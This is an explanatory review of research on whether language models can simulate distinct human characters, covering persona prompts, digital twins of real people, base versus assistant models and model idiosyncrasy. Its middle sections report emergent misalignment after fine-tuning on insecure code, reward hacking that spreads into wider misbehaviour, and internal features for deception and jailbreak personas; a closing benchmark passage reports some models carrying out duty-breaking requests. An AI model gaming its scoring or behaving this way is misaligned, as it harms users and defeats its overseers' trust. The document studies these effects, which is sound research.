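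A simpler explanation is that the successful version's prompt contained the same scores its output was compared against. The version with the texts had to infer an executive's morals from what the executive had said. The researchers counted it as wrong if it disagreed with the text-analysis tool, but the tool may have been wrong instead. The only way to find out would be to ask the executives, which the method was designed to avoid.

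The team next built 181 virtual executives from foundation scores and gave them six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save many. In trait-isolated prompts, they told the model to rely only on the score for the foundation each question related to. In integrated prompts, they let it use all five scores. They ran each kind of prompt five times and compared the results with those of 307 ordinary people.

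Among these people, concern about harm and concern about purity each went with less acceptance of the sacrifice (standardised coefficients of about −.25). With trait-isolated prompts, the effects of most foundations changed direction between runs. The effects were steadier with integrated prompts, which Garzon-Vico and colleagues consider the more human-like condition, but mainly because they were tiny. The coefficient for harm stayed between −.11 and +.04, and all five foundations together explained at most 1.5% of the variation in the virtual executives' answers. A virtual executive's moral profile thus had almost no effect on its choices, whereas GPT-4's characters were far too strongly influenced by their traits in the dilemma studies described earlier.

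The researchers suggest that a weaker aversion to harm might be realistic for executives, who are used to calculating outcomes. That may be true, but no executive answered the dilemmas, and the study did not test whether its simulation of any particular person was accurate.

### Predicting someone's moral choices

Deng, Wang and colleagues, in *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, did compare their simulations with the choices of the people simulated. They had 200 people each answer yes or no to about 300 everyday moral dilemmas. They predicted the answers by training BERT, an older and much smaller language model that sorts text into categories, rather than by prompting. They first trained a group model on the choices of 120 participants, then made a copy for each person, called a proxy agent, and trained it further on that person's own choices.

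The group model correctly predicted 60.2% of an individual's choices and the proxy agents 63.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Using about 200 of a person's own moral choices therefore raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. People saw each dilemma only once, so the maximum possible accuracy is unclear.

The more striking result comes from a second experiment. Deng and colleagues picked dilemmas on which two people's proxy agents disagreed and gave them to the two people. When the people also disagreed, each took the side that their own agent had predicted 77% of the time, compared with 48% for dilemmas picked with an untrained model. This sounds like much better knowledge of the individuals than 63% accuracy, but it is nearly the same result in another form. If each agent is right 63.4% of the time, independently of the other, then when the two people disagree, both agents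 will be right in

$$\frac{.634^2}{.634^2 + .366^2} = 75\%$$

of cases.

The agents had learned something about each person, but it may have been very simple. If someone answers "yes" to two-thirds of all dilemmas, that rate alone makes their answers easier to predict. The agents could have learned each person's rate without learning how that person's answers vary with the situation. Comparing the agents with a program that uses only these rates would show whether they had learned more.

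### A person or a narrower type

Richer information helps a model go beyond demographic stereotypes, at least on attitudes. For 200 participants, Park's team compared each simulation's survey answers with the person's own and with those of a generic simulation that had no information about anybody. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations based on the interview and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

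However, a person's opinions on a hundred subjects can also define a type, though a much narrower one. Several results suggest that the simulations rely mostly on such types. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, the share of matching answers fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the interviews with bullet-point summaries lowered it by less than a point. Peng and colleagues cut their records to about a tenth of the length, with personality scores in place of individual answers, and the twins performed much as before. Zhang and Ma found that answers related to the Big Five predicted people's Big Five responses nearly as well as their entire record did. If the models were picking up what is peculiar to a person, removing so much detail would probably have reduced their accuracy more.

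Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, a conventional statistical method, to predict each GSS answer from a person's other survey answers and demographics, using the answers of about 840 other participants. The trees contain only regularities across people, and they matched 72.6% of answers, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with the interviews and surveys (72.8%). Opus did this without having seen other participants' answers, which is impressive. But the trees' result means that a simulation can be this accurate with regularities alone, if they are detailed enough.

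Researchers also can't restore individuality by adding the missing variety afterwards. Zhang and Ma adjusted the digital twins' answers so that they were distributed like people's, but the adjusted answers correlated less well with those of the real individuals.

The models could still capture some individuality beyond the measured traits. The interviews are the place to look for it, since they contain stories and habits that questionnaires don't cover. A researcher could apply the coherence test described earlier to the simulations based on these interviews, by subtracting the effect of traits from the real and simulated answers and correlating what remains. Park's team has the data for this test, and a clearly positive result would be the best evidence yet that a language model can simulate more than a type of person.

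Their games show that a simulation can have a stable character without having the right one. The team ran the interview-based simulations of 200 participants twice. Choices in the two runs correlated at .84 across simulations, while the participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at only .44. Claude Opus 5.5 apparently used each interview to form a definite way of treating other people's money and played nearly the same way in both runs, but its play had little to do with how the person interviewed had played.

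## Changing the training instead of the prompt

Kaufman thinks the characters in Wubuli's study are cartoonish because a language model returns an average. He writes in Beautiful Minds that if you ask for a cruel person, you get the average of what cruel people sound like, without the particular history that makes somebody's choices their own. He doesn't say where the averaging comes from. If it came from learning to predict text, no language model could play Vera or Tom, because it would blend them into someone who lies four times in ten. If it came from short prompts or assistant training, a different kind of training might remove it.

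### Prediction and averages

A program trained to guess people's heights with the smallest possible squared error will learn to guess the mean. The loss in base training, $-\log p$ for the words that actually came next, is instead lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 30% of people would lie at some point in a conversation, the best predictor gives the lie a probability of 30% and, when generating text, writes the lie 30% of the time.

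Matching the frequencies one answer at a time could still produce a crowd of identical people who each lie 30% of the time. But a person's earlier answers help to predict the later ones, and a good predictor uses them. Suppose that half the people in a town lie on 90% of occasions and the other half on 10%. A model that treated everybody as the average townsperson would always put the chance of a lie at 50%, which costs 1 bit per answer (the loss measured with base-2 logarithms). A better model would take a first lie as a sign that the speaker is probably one of the liars. It would then put the chance of a second lie at

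$$.9 \times .9 + .1 \times .1 = 82\%$$

and its average loss on the second answer would fall to 0.68 bits. So training penalises averaging wherever a text contains several decisions by one person.

When the better model writes, it uses its own first answer in place of the person's, so if it happens to begin with a lie, it will probably lie again. Over many answers, about half of its characters will be habitual liars, half will be mostly honest, and hardly any will lie half the time. The same reasoning applies to situation profiles, since a model that has read about Vera's expenses claims can use them to predict her timesheets. A real model may fall well short of this ideal predictor, especially as few texts record what one person did in forty comparable situations.

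Averaging can still happen at other points. With its randomness turned off, a model gives its most likely answer every time. Asking it what somebody would probably do invites a forecast. The wording of a persona prompt may matter too. Few people introduce themselves as narcissists, so a model told "you are a narcissist" may produce the kind of text found in textbooks, advice columns and fiction about narcissists. That last point is a guess, but researchers have tested the effect of assistant training directly.

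### Base models against assistants

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a dataset of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of behavioural experiments. Each transcript in it covers one participant's whole session. In one experiment, participants see compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to show whether each is a real word. Others involve gambling, economic games or moral dilemmas.

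Binz's team ran the transcripts through open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and recorded how much probability each model gave to what the person actually did. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gap, measured as Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the spread), was .11 for models trained to follow instructions, .14 for reasoning models and .07 for models trained to handle images. These gaps are small (.2 conventionally counts as small) but consistent. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the average gap was .06 for economic games, .12 for reasoning tasks and .18 for language tasks.

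The gap is growing. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, it was .02 in version 2, .04 in version 2.5, .13 in version 3 and .16 in version 3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the widening comes from how developers train them afterwards.

Overconfidence could explain most of the post-trained models' higher loss, but not all of it. Suppose that 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of .70 has an average loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms), while a model that gives it .99 has a loss of 1.39. Both would be right 70% of the time if they had to name one option. Binz and colleagues therefore checked accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of options, and the post-trained models did worse on that as well. So post-training sometimes changes which answer the model rates most likely. The check doesn't show how much of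 the gap is due to overconfidence.

Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that base models pick up from human text. This fits the behaviour of Park's simulated players, who tended to choose as if they cared only about earnings. It also fits Hsu's finding that correlations between questionnaires were as strong in a base version of Llama as in humans, but stronger in the post-trained version.

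Assistant training can't be the only problem, though. Binz's team also began the transcript with facts about the participant, such as age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. These made almost no difference to predictions of that person's responses ($d$ between −.02 and .02), for both base models and assistants. This held even in experiments with children and adults, where age is known to matter.

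The transcripts may explain part of this apparent failure to simulate individuals. By the fortieth response, the model's input includes the person's first 39, which may already reveal most of what an age or an anxiety score would. Many of the tasks also have little to do with character. A better test of whether the models pick up individual habits would replace a participant's earlier responses with those of someone else with the same questionnaire scores. If predictions got worse, the model had been using something particular to the participant.

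Further training does not have to make a model less humanlike. Centaur, a language model trained on an earlier and smaller version of the dataset, predicted people better even in experiments unlike those it had trained on ($d = .28$, with a standard error of .10). The effect depends on the goal of the training, and almost all developers train for helpfulness and correct answers.

### Narrow training, broad changes

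Centaur learned from people in general, but other researchers have trained models towards one kind of character, sometimes unintentionally. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished language models, training them further on a small dataset, to write code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the team called emergent misalignment.

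In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models, with a matched set of secure code as a control. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 (worst behaved) to 100 (best behaved).

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
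| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Anthropic's persona selection model, which treats the assistant as a character that the language model simulates, offers an explanation. Each training example is evidence about who the assistant is. In the form of Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{examples} \mid \text{character}) \times P(\text{character})$$

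Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant initially has a 98% chance of being a competent expert, a 1% chance of being a careless programmer and a 1% chance of being a saboteur, and that these three write insecure code 5%, 50% and 90% of the time. After ten insecure programs in a row, the probability that it is a saboteur is over 99%. The careless programmer becomes unlikely because carelessness would have produced some secure programs. A saboteur would also give bad advice about money or medicine, so the assistant's answers to other questions change too. Training that favours whatever makes the examples likely could have a similar effect, though nobody claims that a neural network performs this calculation explicitly.

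*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that supports this account. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task, and found that it too led to wider misbehaviour. When they trained the model on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad character, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The model had apparently been generalising from what it had learned about which kinds of conduct go together.

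This is better evidence of enactment than any persona prompt gave. Nobody told these models to be evil or named a trait, yet they behaved in new situations consistently with how they behaved in training. But the consistency comes from a regularity, that people who sabotage code are likely to do other harm, and this regularity would make every saboteur alike.

### Features and vectors for bad characters

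Researchers have also looked for the internal changes behind these shifts, using tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as cookery or sarcasm. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to a model's activations produced emergent misalignment, and removing it reduced the misalignment.

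Researchers at Anthropic took a more direct route in the same year. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) summarises their method for finding a "persona vector", which is to run the model with an instruction to be evil, run it again with an instruction to be kind, and take the difference between the average activations $h$:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{kind}}$$

Narrow training moved models along such vectors far enough to account for their misbehaviour. But such a vector can only measure movement between good and evil. A Machiavellian and a sadist would both fall towards the evil end, and the vector would not show how they differ.

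In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders on four open models and found more varied effects. Training on bad examples strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and "jailbreak" personas, the characters users invent to get round a model's restrictions. It weakened features related to safety and being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned them almost to normal.

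Vetter's team then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and deliberate harm. Models may learn what bad people are like largely from such stories, which would help explain why the models' dark characters are more extreme than people who score high on a dark inventory, most of whom are not villains. This remains a conjecture, because a search for the text that activates a feature most strongly tends to turn up extreme examples whatever the model learned from.

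### One bad character or several

If all bad training had the same effect, models would have a single general bad character, much like the one in Wubuli's results. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) looked for differences by training Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six datasets. They then asked the resulting models 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous activities, and also asked them about themselves.

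The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice gave harmful answers and identified themselves as misaligned. For 87% to 93% of the questions, they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. When they had to choose whether a description of a well-behaved AI system or one of a misaligned system fitted them, they chose the misaligned one at least 96% of the time.

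The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice also gave harmful answers (to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions), but they chose the well-behaved description every time. They also tended to reject their own harmful answers when asked which of two answers they would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own harmful answer over an alternative only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers.

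The second group of models may have kept the assistant's usual way of describing itself while their other behaviour changed. That would not make them hypocrites, and so a second distinct bad character, because a hypocrite knows what he is hiding. Weckauff's preliminary look inside the models supports this simpler explanation. The directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were nearly at right angles, so training could move a model along one and hardly affect the other. The split may also reflect how the datasets were made, since one research team made all three datasets that produced frank villains and the other three came from elsewhere.

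There is more evidence for a shared core. Probes that Weckauff and colleagues fitted to one misaligned model also worked on the others, and Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that models trained on different bad datasets converge on similar internal representations. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour varies from question to question, so a single switch from good to evil would be too simple an explanation. The paper also found that a model's activations before the narrow training could partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. Costa and Vicente cite similar work by Li and colleagues, in which the questions that the model represented as most similar to the training data were not affected as one would expect from an evil persona prompt.

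So a misaligned model's behavior varies across situations in a pattern that researchers can partly predict. That resembles a situation profile, but the pattern seems to depend on the model and the training data. Nobody has shown that it amounts to one kind of villain rather than another.

### Training on dark questionnaires

Lulla's team addressed the question of distinct characters most directly, because they trained models to have one dark trait at a time. They first gave questionnaires to 318 people, 277 of whom also had complete results for a set of tasks, including gambling, moral dilemmas and opportunities to lie for money. The team then tried to predict each trait from everything else they had measured, and checked the predictions on participants they had left out. They could predict 54% of the variation in psychopathy and 26% in Machiavellianism. For narcissism the figure was −9%,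 which is worse than guessing the average for everybody. None of the tasks helped to predict psychopathy, and the predictions depended instead on gender, age and two empathy scales.

Lulla and colleagues turned ordinary questionnaires into training data for the models. Each example paired an item, such as one about flattering important people, with the answer of someone as high as possible in the trait, always "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". There were 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, although OpenAI's usage rules excluded 20 of the psychopathy items for its models. The researchers trained eight variants of each of seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Four variants covered the three traits separately and all three together, and the other four were trained on the opposite answers.

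They tested the 56 models on a different inventory, the Short Dark Triad, and on some of the tasks they had given to people. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| | No extra training | Machiavellian training | Narcissistic training | Psychopathic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism score (1–5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Narcissism score (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 |
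| Psychopathy score (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Harm endorsed when it does more good than bad | 50% | 71% | 68% | 71% |
| Harm endorsed when it doesn't | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% |
| Selfish lies, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Skill at reading others' feelings, self-rated (1–5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |

Training on a few dozen questionnaire answers generalised to how the models chose in dilemmas and whether they lied, though none of the examples told them how to choose or to lie. The questionnaire gap described earlier, in which prompts changed what models said about themselves more than what they did, therefore isn't inevitable. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the models were also instructed to simulate a personality profile, so the effect isn't due to training alone.

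The three traits hardly stayed distinct. Every dark variant scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained on, and Machiavellian training raised psychopathy scores more than psychopathic training did. Nearly all of the change was a general rise in dark traits. Across the nine combinations of training and scale, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points. After adjusting for how strong each kind of training was overall and how easily each scale moved, the extra rise on the scale that matched the training was .05 points for Machiavellianism, .22 for narcissism and .04 for psychopathy.

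The narcissistic models were a partial exception, endorsing less harm than the other two, telling slightly more selfish lies, and claiming more skill at reading other people's feelings. The first difference fits the human evidence that narcissism is the least harmful of the three traits. Lulla's team say that the other two differences also match their human data, but that data couldn't predict narcissism in new participants, so the match is weak evidence. The differences in lying are also small compared with the variation between runs and models.

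Lulla and colleagues overstate how well the Machiavellian models match people when they conclude that the models closely mirrored antisocial people. In people, Machiavellianism was linked to endorsing harm that served a greater good, but had almost no separate link to endorsing harm that didn't. Machiavellian training increased the models' endorsement of pointless harm by 32 percentage points and of useful harm by 22, which doesn't fit a strategic personality.

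The dark traits also merge when researchers change the model itself, so prompting can't be the only reason they merged in Wubuli's study. But Lulla's training data, like a one-sentence prompt, described one trait at its extreme and left the others open, and a person who strongly agrees with every Machiavellian statement probably is callous as well. Adding moderate answers to the items for the other two traits would show whether a model can learn to be Machiavellian without becoming a psychopath. All seven models had also been through assistant training, which rewards them for avoiding every kind of bad conduct at once and might teach them to treat bad conduct as a single thing. Repeating the experiment on base models would test that.

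### Side effects on other characters

Training a model towards one bad character also affects the other characters it plays. Costa and Vicente had their models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as 100 different personas, ten times each, with the randomness set very low. Before this training, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating to 19% of the questions. After training on insecure code, it did so for 73%. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%.

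The personas' average answers also moved further apart, by 70% on average across the four models. This was closer to a loss of individuality than a gain, since each persona now tended to be wholly for or wholly against something. A researcher who measured only the differences between characters would mistake it for greater individuality.

The personas also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as the inverse of the spread between repeated answers to the same question. It fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, so the spread roughly quadrupled. Training on secure code reduced consistency by 60%, so most of this loss wasn't specific to bad conduct. After secure code, an answer that changed between repeats usually moved by one point on the six-point scale, while larger jumps were more common after insecure code. GPT-4o's ratings for the same persona and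 question differed by four points or more in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, compared with 2 after secure code and none before training.

They call this "persona-model collapse" and argue that harmful training damages the machinery with which a model represents characters and keeps them apart. In Qwen3, they recorded the activations that 1,000 persona prompts produced and calculated how many dimensions the differences between personas effectively occupied:

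$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th direction. The result would be 10 if the personas differed equally along ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lay along one. The result was lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code or before training, most clearly in the last layers. This comes from one training run of each kind, so it is suggestive at best. But the behavioural results held for four models, and also for GPT-4o on a Big Five questionnaire, where secure code left the share of extreme ratings roughly unchanged.

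Training that has nothing to do with playing characters can therefore make flattening worse. Even harmless training made answers less repeatable, so a researcher who fine-tunes a model to simulate one person should check how stable the model's answers are in that role.

### Reading as experience

A gentler way to give a model a character is to continue its base training on selected text. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) did this with Llama 3 8B, using different collections of text as a rough equivalent of different lives. They made eleven variants, including a "legal analyst" trained on court opinions, a "literary classicist" trained on old books, and a "health advisor" trained on medical papers and Wikipedia. They then gave each variant a Big Five questionnaire with about 1,000 items and concluded that exposure to a domain produces a stable personality profile.

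The scores give little support for this. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variants' averages ranged from 2.77 to 3.27 for openness, 2.93 to 3.46 for conscientiousness and 2.86 to 3.14 for agreeableness. Random answers would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41 across items. The original Llama model averaged between 3.07 and 3.33 on the five traits, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44. It may have been answering almost at random, as a small base model might on a multiple-choice questionnaire.

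Some of the differences between variants could still be real. If each trait had about 200 items, chance alone would typically spread eleven averages over a range of about 0.3 points. Extraversion and agreeableness varied by no more than that, while openness and conscientiousness varied by about 0.5. To find out whether the training text caused these differences, researchers could train two copies on different samples of the same kind of text and see whether their scores matched. They could also test how the variants behave. The study used only the questionnaire and exams of knowledge and reasoning, which don't show whether, for example, the legal analyst would choose to return a lost wallet more often than the classicist.

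The reading was also a poor substitute for one person's experience. A collection of court opinions has thousands of authors and no central character, so at most it could teach a model the manner of a profession. A record of what happened to one person, in order, and what they did about it would come closest to that person's experience.

### Memory and a history

The reader who replied to Kaufman thinks current models lack such a record. In the reader's view, people become who they are through years of rewards, relationships and mistakes, as small early differences grow into large ones. Reading about narcissism doesn't make someone a narcissist. A model answering a prompt has no such past and no lasting memory, so the reader argues that its failure shows only the limits of today's systems. The reader compares Kaufman's conclusion to seeing in 1903 that the first aeroplane couldn't hover and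 deciding that only living things could.

Kaufman offers no reason why a particular life should be beyond computation, and limits his own claim with "at least for now". But the reply is also weak, because how people acquire individuality doesn't establish what any individual must have. The transfer program described earlier drew its characters at random and gave them no past, yet they were as consistent as the invented people. A novelist can likewise invent Vera in an afternoon. Something about the character has to last from one decision to the next, so the reader is right about memory in that limited sense. A history is one source of that continuity, perhaps a very good one, but not the only possible one.

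Researchers have tested parts of the idea in the simulations of real people described earlier. Records of a person's life and choices helped predict their opinions but added little to predictions of their moral or economic choices. However, these studies tested only whether a model could match the person whose records it used. A model could fail to match Vera and still develop an individual character of its own.

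To test that, researchers could give many copies of one model the same description of a moderately dishonest office worker. Each copy would work through several months of simulated decisions and keep notes on what it did and what followed. One might hide a mistake and get away with it, while another might hide one and lose a friend. The researchers would then apply the coherence test described earlier to see whether the differences between copies recurred in new situations. They would also swap two copies' notes to see whether the differences came from the notes. For comparison, another set of copies would receive invented biographies of the same length, describing decisions they had not made. If these characters were just as distinct and consistent, living through the events would have added nothing beyond what a description provides.

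## Stable differences between the models themselves

A language model that can't play Vera and Tom as separate people might still differ from other models in a stable, particular way when it answers as itself, just as an actor who plays every villain the same way can have an unmistakable manner. Another model might play each character distinctly but seem to have little manner of its own.

Many differences between models amount to a house style, a manner that a model applies to nearly everything or that all of one company's models share. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) cites a classifier by Sun and colleagues that could tell which model had written a text 97% of the time, even after paraphrasing. It relied mostly on stock phrases and formatting habits. Such habits can identify a writer, but they don't show whether the writer is honest.

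### Rating a hundred thousand words

To separate individuality from house style, Kriegmair and Wulff had ten open models rate the same 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant a word is, how masculine or feminine it is, and how closely it relates to morality. Each model rated every word five times on every scale, in a fresh conversation each time, which produced 74.9 million ratings in total. The models had 14 to 235 billion parameters and included versions of Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

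The analysis resembles the earlier equation for people, with words in place of situations. The rating of word $i$ by model $j$ on attempt $k$ is

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

- $\mu$ is the overall average.
- $\tau_i$ is the consensus about the word. All the models might find "funeral" less pleasant than "picnic", for example.
- $\beta_j$ is the model's bias, its tendency to give higher or lower ratings than other models whatever the word.
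- $\iota_{ij}$ is idiosyncrasy, the model's particular departure on this particular word.
- $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is noise, the variation between the five attempts.

A model that rates every word one point higher than the others do has only a bias. If it instead rates "rent" two points higher and "promise" two points lower, its average matches the others', but it has an idiosyncrasy on each word. Idiosyncrasy therefore corresponds to a person's situation profile.

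Averaged over the scales, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. Bias and noise made up the remaining half or so. Idiosyncrasy's share ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender. The models thus gave words largely similar ratings for pleasantness but often different ones for gender.

Chance alone would have produced an idiosyncrasy share below 0.033% on every scale. But this test is easy to pass, because two programs with different numbers inside them will nearly always differ consistently in their answers to some questions. The lookup program described earlier would also pass.

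Kriegmair and Wulff's other test is more demanding, because it asks whether a model's departures on different scales fit together. They used a model's idiosyncrasies on 13 scales to predict its idiosyncrasies on the remaining one. They then tried to predict the same idiosyncrasies from those of each other model, and calculated

$$\text{specificity ratio} = \frac{R^2 \text{ using the model's own idiosyncrasies}}{\text{average } R^2 \text{ using another model's}}$$

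where $R^2$ is the share of variation that the prediction explains. A ratio of 1 would mean that any other model's ratings were just as useful. The average ratio for each model was between 1.74 and 3.43. For the raw ratings, which still contain the consensus and the bias, it was only 1.16 to 1.49. So each model's departures do form a pattern of its own, although the ratio doesn't show how strong the pattern is. A ratio of 2 could come from explaining 60% of the variation against 30%, or 2% against 1%.

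The pattern might also reflect gaps in vocabulary, since the list of 107,083 words includes many rare ones. A model that mistook "bole" (a tree trunk) for "bowl" would make related errors in judging how early children learn the word, how it feels to the touch and how much it has to do with taste. Those errors would be a coherent idiosyncrasy but would hardly reflect character. Repeating the analysis with only common words would show how much of the pattern depends on such mistakes. The sample also contained two Qwen models and two gpt-oss models, so comparing the models within each pair could show how much of the pattern is specific to one model rather than shared by models from the same maker.

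Ratings of morality showed substantial overall bias. A stable tendency to stand above or below others is part of a person's individuality, and a model that treats everything as morally significant would have a noticeable character. But of the 14 scales, only the morality scale asked models how much they agreed with a statement, which was that they connected the word with morality or with rules for how they behave. A model that tends to agree with statements would score high whether or not it connected the words with morality.

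Word ratings are also very different from conduct. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the idiosyncrasies in these ratings persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict what a model does. If a model relates "receipt" to morality more than other models do, one could check whether it is also stricter about a false expenses claim.

### Whether a model's preferences fit together

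If a model has values of its own, its choices in new cases should follow from them. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models have coherent preferences, and that these become more coherent with scale. They presented pairs of statements about the world, asked which state of affairs a model preferred, and fitted a utility function (a score for each statement) to the choices. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) objects that a utility function that fits old choices needn't predict new ones.

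Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six variations, three worse and three better, of each statement taken from Mazeika's set. Each statement and its variations formed a seven-step "ladder". GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps, and 100 ladders passed. Each tested model then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each.

Suppose, to invent an example, that a ladder describes a medical treatment, from one that slightly eases a symptom to one that cures the disease, and that the unrelated statement is about a town getting a new library. A model may prefer the library to every treatment, or every treatment to the library, or switch to the treatment at some step. But if it prefers a weak treatment to the library and the library to a stronger treatment, its preferences conflict. Ajayi and colleagues therefore calculated how often a model's rate of choosing the ladder statement never fell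 from one step to the next:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

The table shows the percentage of comparisons that met this condition, for the models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
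| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |

Reasoning helped in five of the six cases, and it helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model most. Size did not have a consistent effect, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both times. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding the ladders.

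Ajayi's team conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent. But the measure is strict, because a single dip in six steps counts as a failure. The average score across all 16 configurations was 59.5%. If dips occurred independently, a model would get that score by going the wrong way on only 8% of steps ($.917^6 = .595$).

The measure also passes a model that always chooses the library, since a rate that stays at zero never falls. This matters for Claude Opus 4.6, whose rates stayed notably flat. With reasoning on, it had the highest score in the study but showed a reliable upward trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest figure of any model. A flat rate makes the test easier to pass, though it isn't a fault, because no improvement in a generator should outweigh somebody's life. The lowest score, 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, may also be misleading, because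 Ajayi's team read that model's preferences from its answer probabilities, which can reveal dips too small to change any of twenty choices.

Their results for individual topics are less certain. The models seemed least coherent about personal freedom and religion, which Ajayi and colleagues attribute to contradictory views in the training text. But only three ladders were about personal freedom and one about religion, while 29 were about American politics.

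A model needs this kind of coherence to have a character, but coherence doesn't establish individuality, because two models could pass the test perfectly and have identical values. The models' actual choices would be more informative about individuality. Every model faced the same ladders and the same 30 statements, so researchers could divide the choices into consensus, bias, idiosyncrasy and noise, as Kriegmair and Wulff did with the word ratings.

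### Irrelevant distractors

A stable character should also withstand details that have nothing to do with the decision. The small Llama model in the experiment mentioned earlier seemed not to, since an unpleasant passage made it much less likely to follow moral rules. However, much of that effect came from adding any story, whatever its mood. The drop of over 30% is relative to having no passage, and pleasant and neutral passages also made this model less likely to follow the rules. Compared with a neutral passage, the largest average drop in clear-cut cases was a little over 10%.

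Shaw and colleagues also told the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances, but this didn't reliably help and made two of the models more sensitive to them. Letting a model reason reduced the effect without removing it. Qwen3-4B's reasoning about one case included the possibility that the user was in a bad mood after an unpleasant experience with a roommate, and what such a person would probably do. Both the passages and the moral choices address the reader as "you", so the model could treat them as one story about one person. If so, some of the apparent instability comes from the model predicting what a character in a bad mood would do.

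The experiment provides little evidence about individuality. Unpleasant passages shifted the models mostly in the same direction, so the effect is largely a shared regularity. Llama's unusual response to pleasant passages might be peculiar to it, but one exception among four models isn't enough to tell.

### Refusing and complying

Philosophy Bench, which Benedict Brady published in 2026, comes closer to measuring how models behave. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, it gives models 100 everyday scenarios with an ethical conflict. In one, a head of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol and enrol a minor in a cancer study. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classify each response by majority vote as based on duties or outcomes.

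Companies' models differed considerably:

- Claude models from version 4.5 onwards were the most duty-bound, particularly about honesty. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a duty.
- Grok 4.2 was the most outcome-oriented of the leading models and carried out requests that others refused, with little moral reflection.
- The GPT-5 models made the fewest outright mistakes (12.8%) but mostly avoided moral language and deferred to the user's preferences.
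- Gemini 3.1 Pro changed most when its instructions told it to reason from duties or from outcomes.

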